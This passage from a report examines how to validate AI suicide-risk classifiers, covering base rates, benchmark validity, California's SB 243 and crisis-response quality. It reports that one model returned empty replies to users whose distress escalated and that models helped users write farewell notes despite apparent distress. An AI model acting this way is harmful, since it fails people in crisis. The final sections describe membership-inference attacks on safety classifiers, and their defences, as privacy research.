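where b is the base rate. Verily's crisis filter had a recall of 0.990 and a specificity of 0.992 on simulated messages, half of which were crises. On the harder Aegis messages, the figures were 0.982 and 0.859. The next table applies both pairs of figures to lower base rates.

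| Base rate | Example | Precision, simulated-message figures | Precision, Aegis figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Verily's test sets | 99% | 87% |
| 3.7% | Unsafe messages in MindGuard's test set | 83% | 21% |
| 0.15% | ChatGPT users in a given week | 16% | 1% |
| 0.05% | Self-harm queries in WildChat | 6% | 0.3% |

The third row uses OpenAI's 2025 estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. Krishnan and colleagues cite the same estimate as more than 1.2 million people a week. The last row comes from *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), which takes the rate from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

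OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of users, but Verily measured its filter's accuracy on single messages. The 16% precision therefore applies only if the filter makes one decision per user per week and is as accurate on a week of conversations as on one message. If instead every user sends 50 messages a week, and users at risk disclose that risk in five of them, only 0.015% of messages contain a disclosure and the precision per message is about 2%.

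The result is even worse if a single flagged message flags the user. If errors were independent, 33% of users who are not at risk (1 − 0.992^50) would be falsely flagged each week, and only about one in 220 flagged users would be at risk. In practice, false alarms probably cluster among users who write about distressing subjects, so they would affect fewer people.

The 0.15% also covers only users who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It leaves out users who have suicidal thoughts without those signs, such as someone who only wishes not to wake up, and it depends on how accurately OpenAI detected the signs.

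### Kane's validity argument

How much error is acceptable depends on what the developer does with the score. The psychometrician Michael Kane proposed in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) that test developers write down every inference that leads from a score to its use, then collect evidence for each. The table applies Kane's approach to a crisis classifier.

| Inference | What the developer assumes | Evidence |
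|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The score follows the written definition | Agreement with people who apply the definition independently |
| Generalization | Other wordings, sources and repeated runs would give the same result | Paraphrases, held-out sources, repeated tests |
| Extrapolation | What the user wrote reflects their state outside the conversation | Questionnaires, interviews, later events |
| Decision | Acting on the score does more good than harm | Trials, follow-up with users, the costs of errors |

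The argument is only as strong as its weakest inference, so high agreement with annotators can't make up for a harmful response. A developer who only enforces a content policy can skip the extrapolation inference, because the policy concerns the text, not the writer's state of mind.

For the decision, a simple calculation gives a minimum precision. If helping a person at risk brings a benefit B and a false alarm does harm H, acting on flags is worthwhile when

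precision × B > (1 − precision) × H.

At 16% precision, the benefit has to be at least 5.4 times the harm. Giving someone a crisis line number almost certainly passes this test, but a police visit may not.

### Four uses of a classifier

| Use | Suitable reference | Tolerable error | Evidence often missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing a content policy | Trained reviewers applying the written policy | Some errors in both directions, if users can appeal | Error rates on unflagged text and for different dialects |
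| Offering crisis resources | Clinicians' labels of what real users have disclosed | Several false alarms per true case, but few misses | Recall for indirect statements, and whether the offer helps |
| Escalating to a person | Clinicians' judgement of urgency from the whole conversation, checked by contacting some users | Few misses, and no more false alarms than staff can review | Precision at the real base rate, and the effects of escalation |
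| Estimating prevalence | Clinicians' labels or questionnaires for a random sample of users | Individual errors are acceptable if their rates are known precisely | Error rates for each group and period |

The number of staff needed for escalation is easy to underestimate. Among a million weekly users with a base rate of 0.15%, a filter as accurate as Verily's on simulated messages would flag about 9,470 people, including 1,485 of the 1,500 at risk. At ten minutes per case, reviewing them would take about 40 full-time staff. A second classifier with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 could cut the queue to about 1,740 people and raise precision to 77%, but would miss a tenth of the true cases the filter caught. This works only if the second classifier's errors are independent of the filter's, because if both make the same mistakes, most of the false alarms will remain.

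A new law also makes some false alarms more harmful. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that chatbot operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Operators could face legal liability if they fail to act, which gives them a reason to flag more conversations. A false alarm could reveal a teenager's private conversation to a parent, which may be dangerous if the conversation was about abuse at home.

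Estimating prevalence may look like the easiest use, because errors in both directions can partly cancel out. But for a rare problem they usually don't. In the example above, the filter flags 0.95% of users, more than six times the true rate. A developer can correct for this with the formula

true rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate),

but only if they know the false alarm rate very precisely. Verily's estimate of 0.8% comes from seven false alarms among 900 messages, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 1.6%. At the lower end the formula gives a true rate of about 0.6%, and at the upper end it gives a negative number. If clinicians instead assessed a random sample of 10,000 users and found 15 at risk, the interval would be about 0.08% to 0.25%, without any classifier.

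### Public benchmarks as references

Developers often use a public benchmark as their reference instead of collecting their own. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (October 2026) examined whether one such benchmark, HarmBench, measures a single attribute. HarmBench tests whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests, and is part of Stanford's HELM Safety suite. On three related datasets in the suite, current models pass an average of 92% to 94% of items, so these datasets no longer distinguish between them.

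Stewart and colleagues analysed the results of 81 chatbots on 398 HarmBench items. If one tendency to refuse explains the results, a statistical model that gives each chatbot a single ability should predict held-out answers about as well as one that gives it several. The best single-ability model had a log-loss of 0.322 (lower is better), while a model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text had a log-loss of 0.258.

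The copyright items account for much of the difference. Whether a chatbot reproduces a song lyric depends partly on whether it memorised the lyric, which has little to do with refusing to help build a weapon. A chatbot that passes all 100 copyright items and 167 of the other 298 scores 67%, the same as one that fails every copyright item but passes 267 of the others and so is much better at refusing dangerous requests.

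Without the copyright items, two abilities still predicted better than one, but only by 0.278 to 0.293. The abilities for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785 in the main analysis. A HarmBench score that excludes the copyright items may therefore be a tolerable summary of refusal, though Stewart and colleagues recommend keeping the behaviours separate. Two language models judged every answer, so some of the pattern could come from the judges.

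Desai and colleagues found weak correlations between safety benchmarks, including those for safety detection, such as Aegis. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did, so two benchmarks may agree largely because both use an LLM judge.

Individual labels can be wrong too. Vajjala (2025), in *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models*, tested five safety classifiers in 18 languages and found harmless prompts among those labelled harmful. One was "Who are the people getting married?" A classifier that correctly treats this prompt as harmless is marked wrong. Some of the dataset's prompts also come from Anthropic's red-teaming collection, so classifiers trained on that collection may have already seen them.

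Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or only on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels. A pass-or-fail benchmark can't show whether a classifier separates a passing thought of suicide from a plan to act tonight.

To estimate how often a model fails in real use, Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests it does not refuse by how common such requests are. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm requests, and 0.05% of WildChat queries are in that category, which gives about one failure per 90,000 queries. The method is sound if the benchmark's requests resemble real ones, but two of the four published results don't follow from the formula. The correct figure is about 0.15% for violence and extremism, not 1.15%, and about 0.9% for sexual content, not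 0.12%, so sexual content has the highest rate instead of violence. The calculation also counts refusing a self-harm request as a success, although someone in crisis needs help.

A developer can still use public benchmarks as a source of texts to relabel under their own written definition.

### What California's SB 243 requires

A weak reference can also become a legal problem. California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Section 22603(d) reads: "An operator shall use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation." The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025).

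The law defines neither "evidence-based" nor "suicidal ideation". It also doesn't specify whether operators should measure messages, conversations or users, what reference they should use, or how many errors are acceptable. An operator could argue that a classifier trained on forum labels is evidence-based because it scored 97% on a test set. A court might instead expect evidence from a clinical instrument such as the Columbia scale, although the scale's validity does not extend to a classifier that uses its level names.

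From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation. The number of referrals is almost useless for measuring accuracy. In the example with a million users, most of the 9,470 referrals would be false alarms, and an operator whose classifier flagged no one would report zero even if it had missed every user at risk.

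Earlier drafts would have required operators to report how often suicidal ideation occurred and submit to regular third-party audits, according to a July 2025 analysis for the California Assembly. The enacted text includes neither requirement. Users injured by a violation can sue, so courts may decide what counts as evidence-based.

SB 243 requires a referral whenever a user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, without distinguishing levels of severity. Its text therefore doesn't support Krishnan and colleagues' argument that such laws are turning the distinction between passive distress and active planning into a compliance requirement. Severity still matters clinically, because a proportionate response depends on it. The 2026 law on alerts to parents, SB 1119, probably leaves SB 243's sentence about evidence-based methods unchanged, since LegiScan's summary in *CA SB1119*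 (2026) lists only section 22602 as amended.

Another California bill, introduced in February 2026, shows how lawmakers could be more specific. BillTrack50 (2026) summarises its trigger as a statement that reasonably indicates an intent to harm oneself or others, based on context and not only on keywords. The chatbot would have to pause the conversation after two such statements within 72 hours, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). Waiting for a second statement could prevent many needless interruptions. If a user sends 20 harmless messages in 72 hours and errors are independent, a specificity of 0.992 gives a 15% chance of at least one false alarm but only a 1% chance of at least two. However, the trigger would exclude people who wish to be dead but don't intend to act, and the summaries include no accuracy standard.

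### Detecting distress and responding well

A referral can be a poor response even when it follows correct detection. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) measured detection and response quality separately. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, and specified what a good reply to each should contain. Three LLM judges checked the replies of 25 models against 6,901 weighted criteria.

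| Criteria | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Provide usable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate the crisis | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one of the actions that clinicians had specified for connecting the user with help. In a sample of 200 conversations with a missed action, 94.5% still included some route to a person or service. If the sample is typical, only about 2% of all recognised crises ended with no such route, and most of the other failures were incomplete or generic guidance.

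The scores also depend on debatable choices. Every conversation had a criterion for disclaimers because the prompt that generated the first drafts asked for one, and clinicians agreed poorly on whether replies met it. The same issue had divided the psychiatrists in Jafari's study. Longer replies also tended to score higher. The leading model wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and a linear adjustment for length would move it from first to seventh. Someone in crisis may not read a reply that long. Rein and colleagues also acknowledge that their scores are only weakly linked to clinicians' overall judgement of a reply.

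Still, the results show why a developer needs a separate reference for the response. If a classifier catches 90% of crises and the chatbot gives complete guidance in 65% of those, only about 58% of people in crisis receive it. Improving recall to 95% would raise this to 62%, whereas giving complete guidance in 85% of detected crises would raise it to 77%.

A filter that reacts to the wrong signal can make things worse. One model in DistressBench returned an empty reply in 34.2% of conversations where the user's distress escalated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. The filter apparently reacted more to agitation than to danger. A benchmark that rewards refusal would count these empty replies as successes.

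Distress is still hard to detect when users don't state it directly. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports on more than 50,000 conversations simulated by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent.

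### The privacy cost of clinical text

Better references for detection and response require text from people who have been in distress, and training a classifier on that text can compromise their privacy. Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider could tell that a particular conversation was in a classifier's training data, in *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*. If the classifier were for mental health, a successful attack could reveal that someone had sought help.

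The risk was highest for ambiguous conversations, because a classifier is more likely to memorise examples that it can't classify by a general rule. Among these, the attack identified 19% of the training conversations labelled as showing distress, while wrongly identifying 5% of conversations that were not in the training data. This creates a conflict, because developers most need these borderline cases.

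The base rate limits what an attacker can conclude. If half of the candidate conversations were in the training data, about 79% of the attack's positive results would be correct. If only 1% were, about 4% would be correct. The attacker also needs a copy of the conversation and access to the classifier's probability scores, which a chatbot's users normally don't see. But an abusive partner or an employer might already have the conversation and have good reason to suspect it was used.

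Hughes and colleagues found that filtering out certain kinds of content gave little protection, but adding random noise to the classifier's output was effective. A developer can avoid this risk by using clinical text only for testing, because a classifier can't memorise conversations it never trained on. A hospital could keep the test set and run the classifier on its own computers, so the developer would receive only the results.

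Testing also needs far less clinical text than training. With 200 confirmed cases, a recall of 90% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Measuring false alarms takes many more conversations, since 3,000 without a false alarm would only show that the rate is probably below 0.1%. Most of these conversations can come from ordinary users who agree to take part, with enough about grief, past attempts and worried friends to make the test realistic.
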